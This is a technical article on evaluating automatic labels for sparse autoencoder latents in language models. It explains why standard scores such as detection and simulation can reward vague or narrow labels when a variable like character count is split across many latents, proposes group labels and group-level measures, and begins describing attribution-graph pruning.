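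EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, used 50 activating passages and only 20 negatives in an earlier version from July 2024. When the numbers are unequal, balanced accuracy is fairer:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{negatives rejected}}{\text{all negatives}}\right)$$

Guessing gives about 0.5 on either measure. For a large SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for labels unrelated to the latent.

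In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the scorer accepts the passage only if every marked token fits the label. In the 2024 version, all 70 test passages activated the latent. The researchers marked tokens that activated it in 50 passages, and in each of the other 20 they marked a similar number of tokens on which it was inactive.

In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's activation value at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values $\hat a$ and the actual values $a$:

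$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, \hat a)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_{\hat a}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. Multiplying every prediction by the same constant doesn't change the score. The usual test text mixes the most strongly activating passages with random ones. Simulation costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing, so researchers seldom run it on many latents.

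The embedding score needs no scorer model to make judgments. A small embedding model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the score is the probability that a random activating passage is closer to the label than a random negative is:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\cos(\mathbf{e}_{\text{label}}, \mathbf{e}_{+}) > \cos(\mathbf{e}_{\text{label}}, \mathbf{e}_{-})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{+}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{-}$ are the vectors of the activating passage and the negative. Many researchers now also compute detection as an AUROC, using the scorer's answers instead of the cosine.

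These scores measure two fairly different things. Fuzzing and simulation depend on which tokens activate the latent, while detection and embedding depend on what kind of passage activates it. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.71 between detection and embedding, and only 0.28 between simulation and embedding. For a variable like the character count, which changes from one token to the next, a test of whole passages is likely to miss most of what matters.

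Current methods differ mainly in their choice of negatives. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares top-activating passages with random ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 50 random negatives per latent, plus up to 50 harder ones that activate a latent with a similar decoder direction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses no negatives. GPT-4o reads a latent's top-activating passages, describes the latent and scores it on a fixed rubric.

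### A finer division scores slightly better

As a hypothetical example, suppose a variable takes all values in its range equally often, and a latent responds to an interval covering a fraction $p$ of that range. The latent's tuning curve is a triangle that rises from 0 to a peak of 1 and falls back to 0. The label states only the interval, and the scorer applies it perfectly, predicting 1 inside the interval and 0 outside.

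The prediction then has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The activation has mean $p/2$ and mean square $p/3$, so its variance is $p/3 - p^2/4$. Their covariance is $p/2 - p^2/2$. Putting these into the formula for the correlation gives

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{p}{4}}}$$

If two latents are active at every value, as with the character count, it takes $2/p$ latents to cover the whole range.

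| Latents covering the variable | Fraction of the range each covers | Simulation score of each label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Labels score slightly better when ten times as many are used for the same variable. Each label loses points because it leaves out how the activation rises and falls within its range, and this omission lowers the score by about the same amount at any width. Wide ranges lose slightly more because less of the text lies outside them, where prediction and activation are both zero. The score approaches 0.87 as the range narrows, so a dictionary could divide the variable into a thousand pieces without lowering any label's score. The formula doesn't include the number of labels needed to describe one variable.

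Real tuning curves aren't exact triangles, and the character-count latents have wider ranges at higher counts. A difference of 0.02 would also be far too small to see in practice. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how reliable the scores are on about 250 latents each in Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. Its main statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of score variation due to stable differences between latents, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the random draw of activating passages changed, the value was about zero for simulation in both models, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. So a single run isn't enough to tell whether the label for 35 to 55 characters is better than the one for 45 to 65.

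### Random negatives rarely contain the variable

Detection has a different weakness, which a second illustration makes clear. Take the latent that is active from about 35 to 55 characters into a line, and give it the vague label "line-wrapped text". Assume that 1% of random passages are line-wrapped and that the scorer always recognizes them. Every activating passage is wrapped, so the scorer accepts them all. It also correctly rejects the 99% of random negatives that aren't wrapped. The balanced accuracy is

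$$\frac{1 + 0.99}{2} = 0.995$$

although the label doesn't mention the character count. With 100 random negatives, there is a 37% chance that none of them is wrapped, and then the vague label gets a perfect score.

A near-miss negative is a non-activating example that differs from the activating ones only in the value of the variable. Here that means wrapped text with a different character count. If we keep the same label and latent but make all the negatives near misses, the scorer wrongly accepts every one, and the balanced accuracy falls to $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$, the same as guessing.

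EleutherAI described the general problem in 2024, using the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but random negatives seldom contain the word, so the scorer has few chances to make a mistake. Paulo and colleagues add that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text, which leaves random negatives too varied to test whether a label is specific enough. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and latents become more specific.

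For the character count, even finding near-miss negatives takes some care. The standard passage is 32 tokens long, or roughly 128 characters at about four characters per token. In text wrapped at 80 characters, a passage of that length passes through every character count at least once, so the latent for counts of 35 to 55 will be active somewhere in nearly all such passages. The test therefore has to be about one particular token rather than a whole passage. This is possible with examples like those in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which each consist of a target token and up to 32 tokens before it.

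Fuzzing can solve this only if scorers can do the task. The wrongly marked tokens can come from the same wrapped passage and so sit at other character counts. With the label "line-wrapped text", the scorer has no reason to reject them, so the score should fall to about 0.5. But in EleutherAI's 2024 tests, scorers failed completely to recognize wrongly marked passages, and the researchers suspected that the task was too hard. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that rewording a label changed its fuzzing score a good deal. The intraclass correlation across rewordings was 0.24 and 0.27 in the two models, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection.

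A label's fuzzing score also depends on where the wrong marks fall. In Paulo and colleagues' study, one latent's label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The wrong marks were mostly on text outside any web address, so the scorer could easily reject them. For simulation, the scorer had to work out which part of the address activated the latent, and the label didn't include that information. A vague label for a character-count latent could also score high on fuzzing and low on simulation.

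Harder negatives are available, but they may not differ from the activating passages in the right way. Delphi, the current version of the pipeline, has an option, off by default, to pick negatives that are similar in meaning to the activating passages, according to EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*. This should help with temperature, because passages about hot weather are similar in meaning to passages about cold weather. It should help much less with the character count, because a passage's meaning hardly depends on where its lines break. Negatives on which a similar latent is active are more promising if neighboring tiles have similar decoder directions, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that they often don't.

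### Three failures behind the scores

A label can fail a reader in three ways here, and the usual scores don't tell them apart.

Sometimes a label is correct but narrow. "Cold weather and its effects" may describe a temperature latent very well and deserve a high score. The label doesn't show that other latents cover the rest of the temperature scale, and a stricter test of this one label wouldn't reveal that either, because it is a fact about the whole group. Stricter tests could even make the problem harder to notice by confirming each label separately.

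In other cases the label is vague and misses the variable. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't distinguish the newline latents by reading activating examples alone. An explainer model works from the same kind of evidence, so we would expect its labels to be vague too. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that better automatic labels, written by agents that can run their own tests, would have sped up their work.

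In T-Tech's study, the automatic labels that missed position tracking often sounded plausible. They came from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent. The researchers give no scores for these labels and don't count how many were wrong. Their finding shows that latents tiling a variable can get vague labels, but it doesn't show that such labels score well.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) give a reason to expect vague labels more widely. An SAE has a fixed number of latents and no limit on how similar two of them can be, so two latents can each be interpretable but not clearly different. They found latents on similar themes hard to tell apart in open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

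Writing new text from a label and checking whether it activates the latent can expose some vague labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent whose Neuronpedia label was about web development instructions. Text written from that label didn't activate the latent, because it responds specifically to the programming language Dart and certain names used in Dart code. But "line-wrapped text" would pass this test as a label for a latent that is active from 35 to 55 characters into a line, because every 60-character line goes through that range.

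In the third failure, the label is correct but the scorer can't apply it. The scorer is a language model, so it has to work out the character count itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this internally with a typical error of about five characters, judging by the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on its activations. A scorer could do better by counting step by step, but Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt allows only a list of ones and zeros as the answer. A 32-token passage may also start in the middle of a line, after the last line break, in which case even perfect counting can't recover the position in the line.

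Suppose the latents have triangular tuning curves and the scorer's predicted range is off by 10 characters on a scale of 150. With ten latents, each covering 30 characters, the simulation score falls from 0.84 to 0.61. With a hundred latents, each covering 3 characters, the predicted range no longer overlaps the real one and the score is about zero. Dividing the scale more finely therefore lowers the score sharply unless the scorer can measure the variable accurately, in which case the score rises slightly.

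The table applies these assumptions to a latent that covers a fifth of the range. In the last row, the scorer can't count characters and relies on whether the text is wrapped. For detection, the scorer judges whether the latent is active on the last token of the passage.

| Label and scorer | Detection, random negatives | Detection, near-miss negatives | Simulation on wrapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
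| Correct range, scorer counts exactly | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| "Line-wrapped text" | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct range, scorer can't count | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical. (A constant prediction has no variance, so its correlation is undefined, and the table counts it as zero.) A low score on near-miss negatives can therefore mean that either the label or the scorer is bad, so deleting every low-scoring label may remove correct ones. A program that counts the characters could show which one is bad. With random negatives, all three rows are within 0.005 of each other, so the difference is hidden.

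Labels written by people can also get scores that don't match their quality. *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports an experiment in which human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools wrote labels that scored lower on detection and fuzzing than Delphi's automatic ones. The experts may have written worse labels, or they may have included information that doesn't raise the scores. Paulo and colleagues found reasonable agreement between people's ratings and the automatic scores, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. But their raters also judged one label against one passage at a time, so they couldn't notice that several labels belonged to the same variable.

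### What averaging does

Papers that compare dictionaries usually report an average over latents. *ScopeSAE*, for example, draws 100 latents at random from those that pass some activity filters and reports their mean score as the interpretability of the dictionary. If variable $v$ has $m_v$ latents with an average score of $s_v$, then the expected result is

$$\bar s = \frac{\sum_v m_v\, s_v}{\sum_v m_v}$$

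A concept with one latent counts once, and a variable split into a hundred latents counts a hundred times.

Suppose a dictionary has 90 latents for things that are simply present or absent, whose labels average 0.75, and ten latents for the character count, whose labels score 0.84. The mean label score is 0.76. A second dictionary has the same 90 latents but uses a hundred for the character count, and these score 0.86, as in the first illustration, which raises the mean to 0.81. More than half the labels in a random sample from this dictionary would be for the character count. Both dictionaries represent the same 91 things, and both would average 0.75 if each thing counted once.

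The extra weight lowers a dictionary's overall score when its tiles score badly. A scorer that can't count characters would give all hundred of those labels a low score, making the second dictionary look much worse than the first. Activity filters also affect the comparison, because a narrow tile of a rare variable may not be active often enough to enter the sample.

This is a practical problem because averages are more stable than individual scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the mean detection score for Pythia 160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different collections of text, although the scores of individual latents varied a lot. A shift of 0.05 in the mean, as in the example, would therefore look like a real difference between dictionaries. The dictionaries would differ in how finely they divide one variable, not in how well anyone can understand them.

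### Evidence from checking pairs of latents

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that good individual labels can hide a bad division. It introduces a tool for checking automatic labels by hand and tests an SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models wrote a label for each latent, and each label got detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, with random negatives. Three researchers with interpretability experience then spent about two hours each sorting the latents into five categories.

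One category, incoherent splitting, is for two latents that divide a single concept without a sensible boundary. The tool shows the activating passages of two latents together to help find such cases. One researcher noticed a latent that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". The first seemed to be active on every word with that prefix except "state". Each label accurately described its own latent, and the researcher noticed the problem only when reading the two side by side.

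After labeling some pairs by hand, each researcher let a classifier extend those judgments to the rest of the dictionary.

| Researcher | Pairs labeled by hand | Latents judged incoherently split, by hand | After the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 59 | 26 | 57 |
| P2 | 79 | 16 | 18 |
| P3 | 59 | 14 | 42 |

Even the largest total is only 0.35% of the dictionary. But the totals depend heavily on which pairs each person saw. P2's classifier found only two latents that P2 had not already marked. The classifiers were also unreliable. Kim and colleagues later built a reference set from the 233 latents that at least one researcher had put in a final category. One coauthor decided the correct category for each after reading a language model's reasoning. The manual judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the five categories and has a maximum of 1, while the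 classifiers' judgments scored 0.23 to 0.29.

These totals can't be used to estimate how common tiling is. The "sta" and "state" latents divide up a set of words, not a continuous variable. The tool only offered pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, which can exclude latents on the same manifold. Even if a tiled pair had come up, the category might not have fit, because someone comparing a latent for cold weather with one for extreme heat would probably find the distinction sensible and approve both. The example still shows that two accurate labels can hide a relation that is obvious when the latents appear together.

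Kim and colleagues also tested how well fixed cutoffs on decoder similarity and on the scores could sort the latents without human judgment. This score-only baseline had a macro-F1 of 0.36. It correctly identified 84% of the well-explained latents, but also put 58% of the latents with no coherent pattern into that category. A stricter cutoff would have changed the balance between these errors, and the reference set contains unusually many difficult cases. Still, the result gives good reason not to treat a score above some threshold as proof that a label is good. The researchers paid little attention to the scores, and none of them changed a judgment because of one.

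### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have measured how label scores change with the width of a latent's range. T-Tech's researchers and Gurnee and colleagues plotted tuning curves, and Kim and colleagues reported label scores, but none reported both. The claim that narrow ranges score highly therefore rests on the calculations above and on what researchers know about random negatives. Those calculations also show that scores should depend on the variable. Narrow temperature ranges could well score highly, because a scorer can read a temperature straight from the text, while scores for narrow character ranges could be high or low depending on the test.

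The closest evidence is about dictionary size, and it is mixed. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents scored higher, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* cites another evaluation in which larger dictionaries scored lower. Dictionary size is also a poor substitute for range width, because a larger dictionary doesn't always divide a variable more finely, as the character count showed.

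A direct test wouldn't take much new work. Someone could take the position latents that T-Tech's researchers ranked, score their Neuronpedia labels with both random and near-miss negatives, and plot the scores against the width of each latent's tuning curve.

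## Labeling and scoring the group instead of the single latent

A group label for the ten character-count latents would name the variable once and list each latent's range under it. No published labeling method seems to write such labels. Newer labelers do test each label on text designed to prove it wrong, which the standard pipeline does not.

### Labelers that run their own tests

The standard pipeline writes a label in a single pass over existing passages. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop instead, with GPT-5 in every role. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a new text that should activate the latent, and a program measures the actual activation. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries another text. At the end, it reviews the evidence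 and combines the remaining explanations into one label.

For example, Neuronpedia's label for one latent in Qwen3 4B described English negative contractions ending in "n't". The latent didn't activate on SAGE's test texts with "won't" and "don't", and SAGE's final label described only "can't".

Han and colleagues tested the loop on 120 latents from three models, comparing its labels with labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass. Their main measure was generative accuracy. A model writes new sentences from the label, and the score is the share of those sentences that bring the latent to at least half of its highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers tested, generative accuracy was 0.30 with the single-pass labels and 0.59 with the loop's labels. The simulation score rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. So the loop helps much more with writing text that activates a latent than with predicting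 when existing text will.

Generative accuracy has no negatives, so a label that is too narrow loses nothing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, made near misses part of the score. Their agent, DAFI, has a language model write prompts that should activate the latent according to the label, and boundary prompts that are close in meaning but shouldn't. If Act is the share of the first kind that activates the latent and Bnd is the share of boundary prompts that doesn't, the score is

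$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\text{Act}\cdot\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}$$

On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%, and both used about 0.8 million tokens per latent. The comparison is biased toward DAFI because DAFI revises its labels until they do well on this same score.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a third agent, which tests each explanation on 12 predicted positives and 12 matched negatives, then ranks the explanations on seven measures. A revised explanation came first for 64% of latents when GPT-4o mini did the labeling, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label competed with up to four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The individual cases are more convincing. One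 latent responds to informal French, but its original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions corrected this.

All three agents explain one latent at a time, and their loops tend to replace a label that names the whole variable with one that names only part of its range. Suppose a latent responds to the coldest fifth of a temperature scale, and its first label is "temperature". If the test prompts are spread evenly over the scale, only a fifth of them activate the latent. Even if every boundary prompt gives the expected result, DAFI's score is $2 \times 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.33$. The prescribed repair is to "narrow the hypothesis to the observed token pattern", and the label "cold weather" then scores 1.

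The tests also work better for some variables than for others. Under SAGE's instructions, follow-up tests are three to ten words long, which is too short for a wrapped paragraph. DAFI can insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. This reveals latents that depend on the current token, but it doesn't vary the character count at which the token starts. An agent that could write and run its own text-wrapping program would avoid both limits.

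### Labels from directions and clusters of labels

Another type of labeler, sometimes called a verbalizer, is a language model that produces a label from a latent's decoder direction. *SAEExplainer* first trains its model to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. The model then writes several candidate labels for each new latent, another model writes texts from each candidate, and the latent's highest activation on those texts is the candidate's score. Two more rounds of training teach the model to prefer higher-scoring candidates. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, its labels reached 46% generative accuracy, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for the best labels available there. But the training score can't teach the model to include a character range in its label, because "line-wrapped text" would also score high.

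Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, come closest to labeling more than one latent. They add a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while the model processes a fixed prompt, and the model then generates the label. When they added two directions, the label combined both meanings. A latent for exhaustion and one for deadlines gave "deadlines and exhaustion", and a latent for enthusiasm and one for coffee gave "love of coffee". These are selected examples, and no one has measured how often this works. Even for single latents sampled from the whole dictionary, the labels agreed with carefully filtered Neuronpedia labels only 52% to 56% of the time.

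Adding directions would probably not recover a variable. The directions for 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65 characters add up to a direction near the point on the curve for about 50 characters. The best label for that sum would be "about 50 characters", which names another value of the variable rather than the variable itself. Training a verbalizer on sets of directions paired with group labels might work better, but someone would first have to write those labels.

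Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, group latents by their labels instead. They turned the labels of 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2 into vectors and built a map that places similar labels close together. An analyst then gave the clusters names such as "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". That name describes a topic rather than a variable, because it has no values to put in order. The clusters also can't be more accurate than the labels. For example, ten character-count latents with vague labels about newlines would end up among dozens of other newline latents.

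### A protocol for group labels

A group label should contain the variable, its unit and range, the contexts in which the latents respond to it, and each latent's tuning curve. For the character count, the variable is the number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, in text wrapped at a fixed width. Two of the ten latents would have the entries "about 35 to 55" and "about 45 to 65". Each entry should also include anything else the latent responds to, such as line width.

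The steps below combine published methods with proposals.

1. Find a candidate group and plot each latent's tuning curve. Several teams have done this for known variables.
2. Write one label for the whole group. This is a proposal.
3. Test the label on near-miss negatives. Liu and colleagues and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do something similar for single latents.
4. Sweep the variable through new text, including values and contexts that the label's writer never saw. This is routine for probes but seems to be new for labels.
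5. If the scorer can't work out the variable's value, measure it and put it in the prompt. This is a proposal.
6. Compute measures for the group as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues have measured how well groups rebuild activations, but most of the measures defined below are proposals.
7. When comparing dictionaries, average over variables instead of latents. This is a proposal.

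The protocol need not require more compute than current methods. At DAFI's rate, ten separate labels would take about 7.6 million language-model tokens. T-Tech's sweep only required running the model over 1,000 documents, and one label can then cover the whole group.

Whoever writes the label should look at the tuning curves before reading any automatic labels. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one researcher read summaries of the automatic labels before the activating passages, and later had to reverse three judgments. The two who started with the passages didn't have this problem. That is very little evidence, but looking at the curves first adds no work. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting a latent in isolation can suggest a meaning that isn't there.

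A group label can also name a variable that the group doesn't represent. Sorting any ten narrow latents by their peaks can produce something that looks like a scale. One check is to mix the real group with decoys, which are random sets of latents that are active about as often. The label writer isn't told which sets are real and may answer "no common variable". If the writer names a variable for many of the decoys, the name for the real group is only weak evidence that its latents share one.

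Another check is to find the peaks again in a different kind of text, such as wrapped code comments instead of wrapped prose. If ten latents had no inherent order, the chance of seeing the same order twice would be about 1 in 3.6 million.

A simpler label may also explain the data just as well. For example, "inside or outside a bracket" might fit as well as "bracket depth". Removing depth 0 from the test distinguishes the two labels, because the remaining depths are all inside a bracket and only a group that encodes depth would still separate them.

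Moving the previous line break creates near-miss negatives by putting the same token 20, 50 or 80 characters into the line. For temperature, a near-miss negative can change only the number in the sentence. Prices and page numbers can also serve as negatives, to test the context specified in the label.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a matching test that would work well for labels within a group. A model is given the evidence for one latent and chooses its description from ten candidates, nine of which belong to other latents. It chose correctly 79.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If all ten candidates came from the same group, the model could choose reliably only if the labels gave each latent's range accurately.

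Holding out only the odd character counts is too easy a test, because the curves are smooth and the writer can predict the odd counts from the even ones. Removing a whole latent is a harder test. The other nine should leave a gap in the line, and a reader can predict from the group label, but not from a set of separate labels, that the dictionary contains a latent that peaks there. Holding out line widths is also useful, because it shows whether the writer has confused the character count with the space remaining.

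Giving the scorer the measured value keeps its counting errors from being mistaken for bad labels. For example, a program can add a note that the target token is 47 characters into its line. But this note alone would hint that the character count matters, so the prompt should also include other measurements, such as the line width, the number of words in the sentence and the token's position in the document. The scorer then needs the label to know which measurement to use.

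### Measures for a whole group

The most direct measure is how accurately someone could work out the variable from the group. Let $G$ be the set of latents and $\tau_i$ the tuning curve that the label gives for latent $i$. The label's estimate for an input $\mathbf{x}$ is the value at which the curves best match the actual activations:

$$\hat v(\mathbf{x}) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i \in G} \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}) - \tau_i(v)\big)^2$$

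The decoding error is the typical difference between $\hat v$ and the true value on new text. A regression trained on the latents' activations might have a lower error, but it would test the latents rather than the label. Comparing the decoding error with the error of a probe on the full activations shows how much information about the variable the group lacks.

Activation values are a stricter basis for labeling and scoring a group of latents than decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of drawing the manifolds for days and colors from the top three latents of each. Projecting the activations onto the space of the decoder directions preserved the shape better than the other methods, including using the latents' activation values as coordinates. A graph or a list of active latents contains only activation values, so the label should work with those.

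Coverage is the share of the variable's range over which at least one latent in the group reaches half its peak activation. It reveals gaps that a low average error could hide. If a group covers temperatures from −10 to 40 degrees but none above 40, its label should give that range.

The third measure is how much of each latent's variance the variable explains:

$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\tau_i(v)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f_i)}$$

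Both variances are over tokens, so common values count more. If a scorer uses the tuning curve as its prediction, the correlation with the actual activations is exactly $\eta_i$, and no other prediction from this variable alone can do better. $\eta_i$ is therefore a ceiling on the simulation score, so if $\eta_i^2$ is 0.25, even a perfect label for the variable can't score above 0.5. When the ceiling is high, a low score means that there is a problem with either the label or the scorer. A low ceiling means that the latent also responds to something else.

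Computing the share on both ordinary and swept text catches latents that respond to a number in any context. On ordinary text, "no temperature mentioned" can count as another value.

Some latents respond to two variables, and the same measure can detect them. Averaging the activations for every combination of the two values and recomputing the share of variance explained shows how much the second variable adds. If the character count alone explains 50% of a latent's variance and the count and line width together explain 90%, the latent's entry should list both. This calculation requires a lot of text. With 28 evenly spaced widths from 15 to 150 characters, there are about 2,300 possible combinations of count and width, so in a sample of 23,000 tokens, pure noise would appear to explain about 10% of the variance. Computing the averages on one half of the text and testing them on the other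 half removes this error.

Sometimes the second variable is part of the first. For example, a group label for years should list the latents for the last digit and those for the decade as two components. The agents can also help, since Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use them to flag a latent when two explanations with different meanings do about equally well. One flagged latent responded to both code and medical research terms.

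Description length, counted in words and numbers, measures how much someone has to read. A short but vague label would score well, so comparing lengths is only meaningful when the labels have similar decoding errors.

A comparison of dictionaries should average scores within each group first and then across groups, counting each ungrouped latent as its own group. Splitting a variable into more latents then doesn't change its weight. However, latents in undiscovered groups are still counted separately, so the result depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for groups. Reporting the per-latent average as well would show how much the grouping matters.

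### The character count from start to finish

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the ten latents have peaks 15 characters apart, from 7.5 to 142.5, and each tuning curve is a triangle that reaches zero 15 characters on either side of its peak. Two latents are then active at almost every count. Suppose also that each active latent's value varies randomly by about 10% of its maximum.

If the latents are labeled separately, the third latent's label is "active from 23 to 52 characters after the last line break in text wrapped to a fixed width", and the fourth's is the same except that the range is "38 to 67". At a count of 50, both are active. Someone who has both labels and notices that they describe the same variable can conclude that the count is between 38 and 52. The middle of that range is 45, so the best guess is off by 5.

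The group label includes the tuning curves, so the count can be estimated from the latents' activations. If the third latent is at about 17% of its peak and the fourth at about 83%, the count is about 83% of the way from 37.5, where the third latent peaks, to 52.5, where the fourth peaks, which is about 50.

| Measure | Ten range labels | One group label |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with near-miss negatives | 1 | 1 |
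| Simulation score | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Typical decoding error, in characters | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Length, in words and numbers | about 180 | about 45 |
| Weight in a dictionary's average | 10 | 1 |

The first row is a tie because every range label is accurate.

The second and third rows improve because the group label includes tuning curves, which ten separate labels could also include. Only the group label shows that these ten latents, out of perhaps millions, measure one quantity. Without that information, a reader has no reason to combine them, and the label for one active latent only narrows the count to a range of 30 characters. The group label also grows more slowly as latents are added. For a hundred latents, the separate labels would take about 1,800 words, while the group label would need about 90 more numbers.

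The gap test is easy to run on this example. The ten latents together cover the whole line, but without the fourth, no latent reaches half its peak between 45 and 60 characters, and coverage drops to 90%. The group label therefore predicts another latent with a peak near 52.5. Finding that latent in the dictionary would be good evidence for the label, because the label's writer never saw it.

In real data, the ranges widen along the line, so each latent needs its own start, peak and end, which adds about 20 numbers to the label. The decoding error will also be larger. Even the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on the full activations were typically off by about five characters, so an error near five would be a good result for the group.

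### Latents that need a label of their own

A latent that responds to a narrow range of values can have a meaning beyond its place on a scale. For example, water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, many countries treat people as adults at 18, and September 11 is the date of the 2001 attacks. A group label that lists a latent only as "30 to 34 degrees" might leave out the most important fact about it, which is its connection to freezing.

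In an ordinary tiling, a latent's tuning curve should be about as wide and tall as its neighbors' curves. A much sharper or taller curve at a meaningful value suggests that the latent represents more than the number itself. A second check is to test the latents on text that refers to the value without giving a number. If the latent for 32 degrees is active on "the pond froze overnight" and its neighbors aren't, it probably represents freezing.

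A label based only on activating text can miss part of a latent's role, because the latent also affects the model's output. Liu and colleagues raise a latent's activation and record which next tokens become more likely. Among 215 latents with good labels for both inputs and outputs, about 71% promoted something different in meaning from what activated them. For example, a latent that responds to tourism promoted place names such as Malibu and Kauai.

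To test a suspected special value, one can run the same intervention on its latent and the two neighboring latents. In an ordinary tiling, the effects should change gradually from one latent to the next. If only the middle latent strongly promotes words like "ice", it has a role of its own. All three interventions should have the same strength because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, changing a single latent can push the activations off the manifold. With equal strength, any strange effects this causes should at least be similar for all three. No one seems to have tried this comparison on a tiled variable. A latent that passes the test should keep its own label as well as its place in the group, and a dictionary's average should count it separately.

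## Tracing a circuit that runs through a divided variable

An attribution graph doesn't mark which latents belong together. Every active latent gets its own node, so a variable that ten latents tile is split across several nodes, and different prompts involve different nodes. The line-breaking study best shows the drawbacks of this, because Gurnee and colleagues worked out the same circuit twice, first in terms of latents and then in terms of geometry.

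### From a prompt to a pruned graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is a crude substitute. In their small 18-layer research model, the version with the transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. They therefore build a local version for each prompt they study, adding the reconstruction errors back in as constants and keeping the attention patterns fixed. This version gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt by construction, so the match doesn't test whether the graph is accurate.

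An edge covers only a direct effect, while an early latent mostly acts through other latents. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edge weights and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path, and the matrix

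$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the paths of every length. A node's influence is its total effect on the output nodes, with each output weighted by its probability. For example, an output might get 60% of its input from latent X and 40% from latent Y. If X gets half of its input from latent P, and Y gets all of its input from P, then P has an influence of $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$, although no edge connects it to the output.

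Pruning sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down until they hold 80% of the total. It then ranks the remaining edges in a similar way and keeps 98%. The table shows how the node threshold affects the graph of one acronym prompt. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by influence, that comes from something in the graph rather than from an error term or a pruned node.

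| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to get readable graphs. The open-source tool described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* uses the same two thresholds by default. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, which automates part of interpreting the graphs, also selects nodes by cumulative influence.

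Influence predicts the results of interventions fairly well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in turn and measured how much the downstream latents changed. The rank correlation between that change and the influence in the graph was 0.72. The predictions are good for a few layers after the intervention but much worse in later layers.

### The line-breaking circuit in latents

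The main example in the study is a passage about a chemical element, wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line stops after "also called", 42 characters in. The next word is "aluminum", which would take the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline, and it does. In a second version, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

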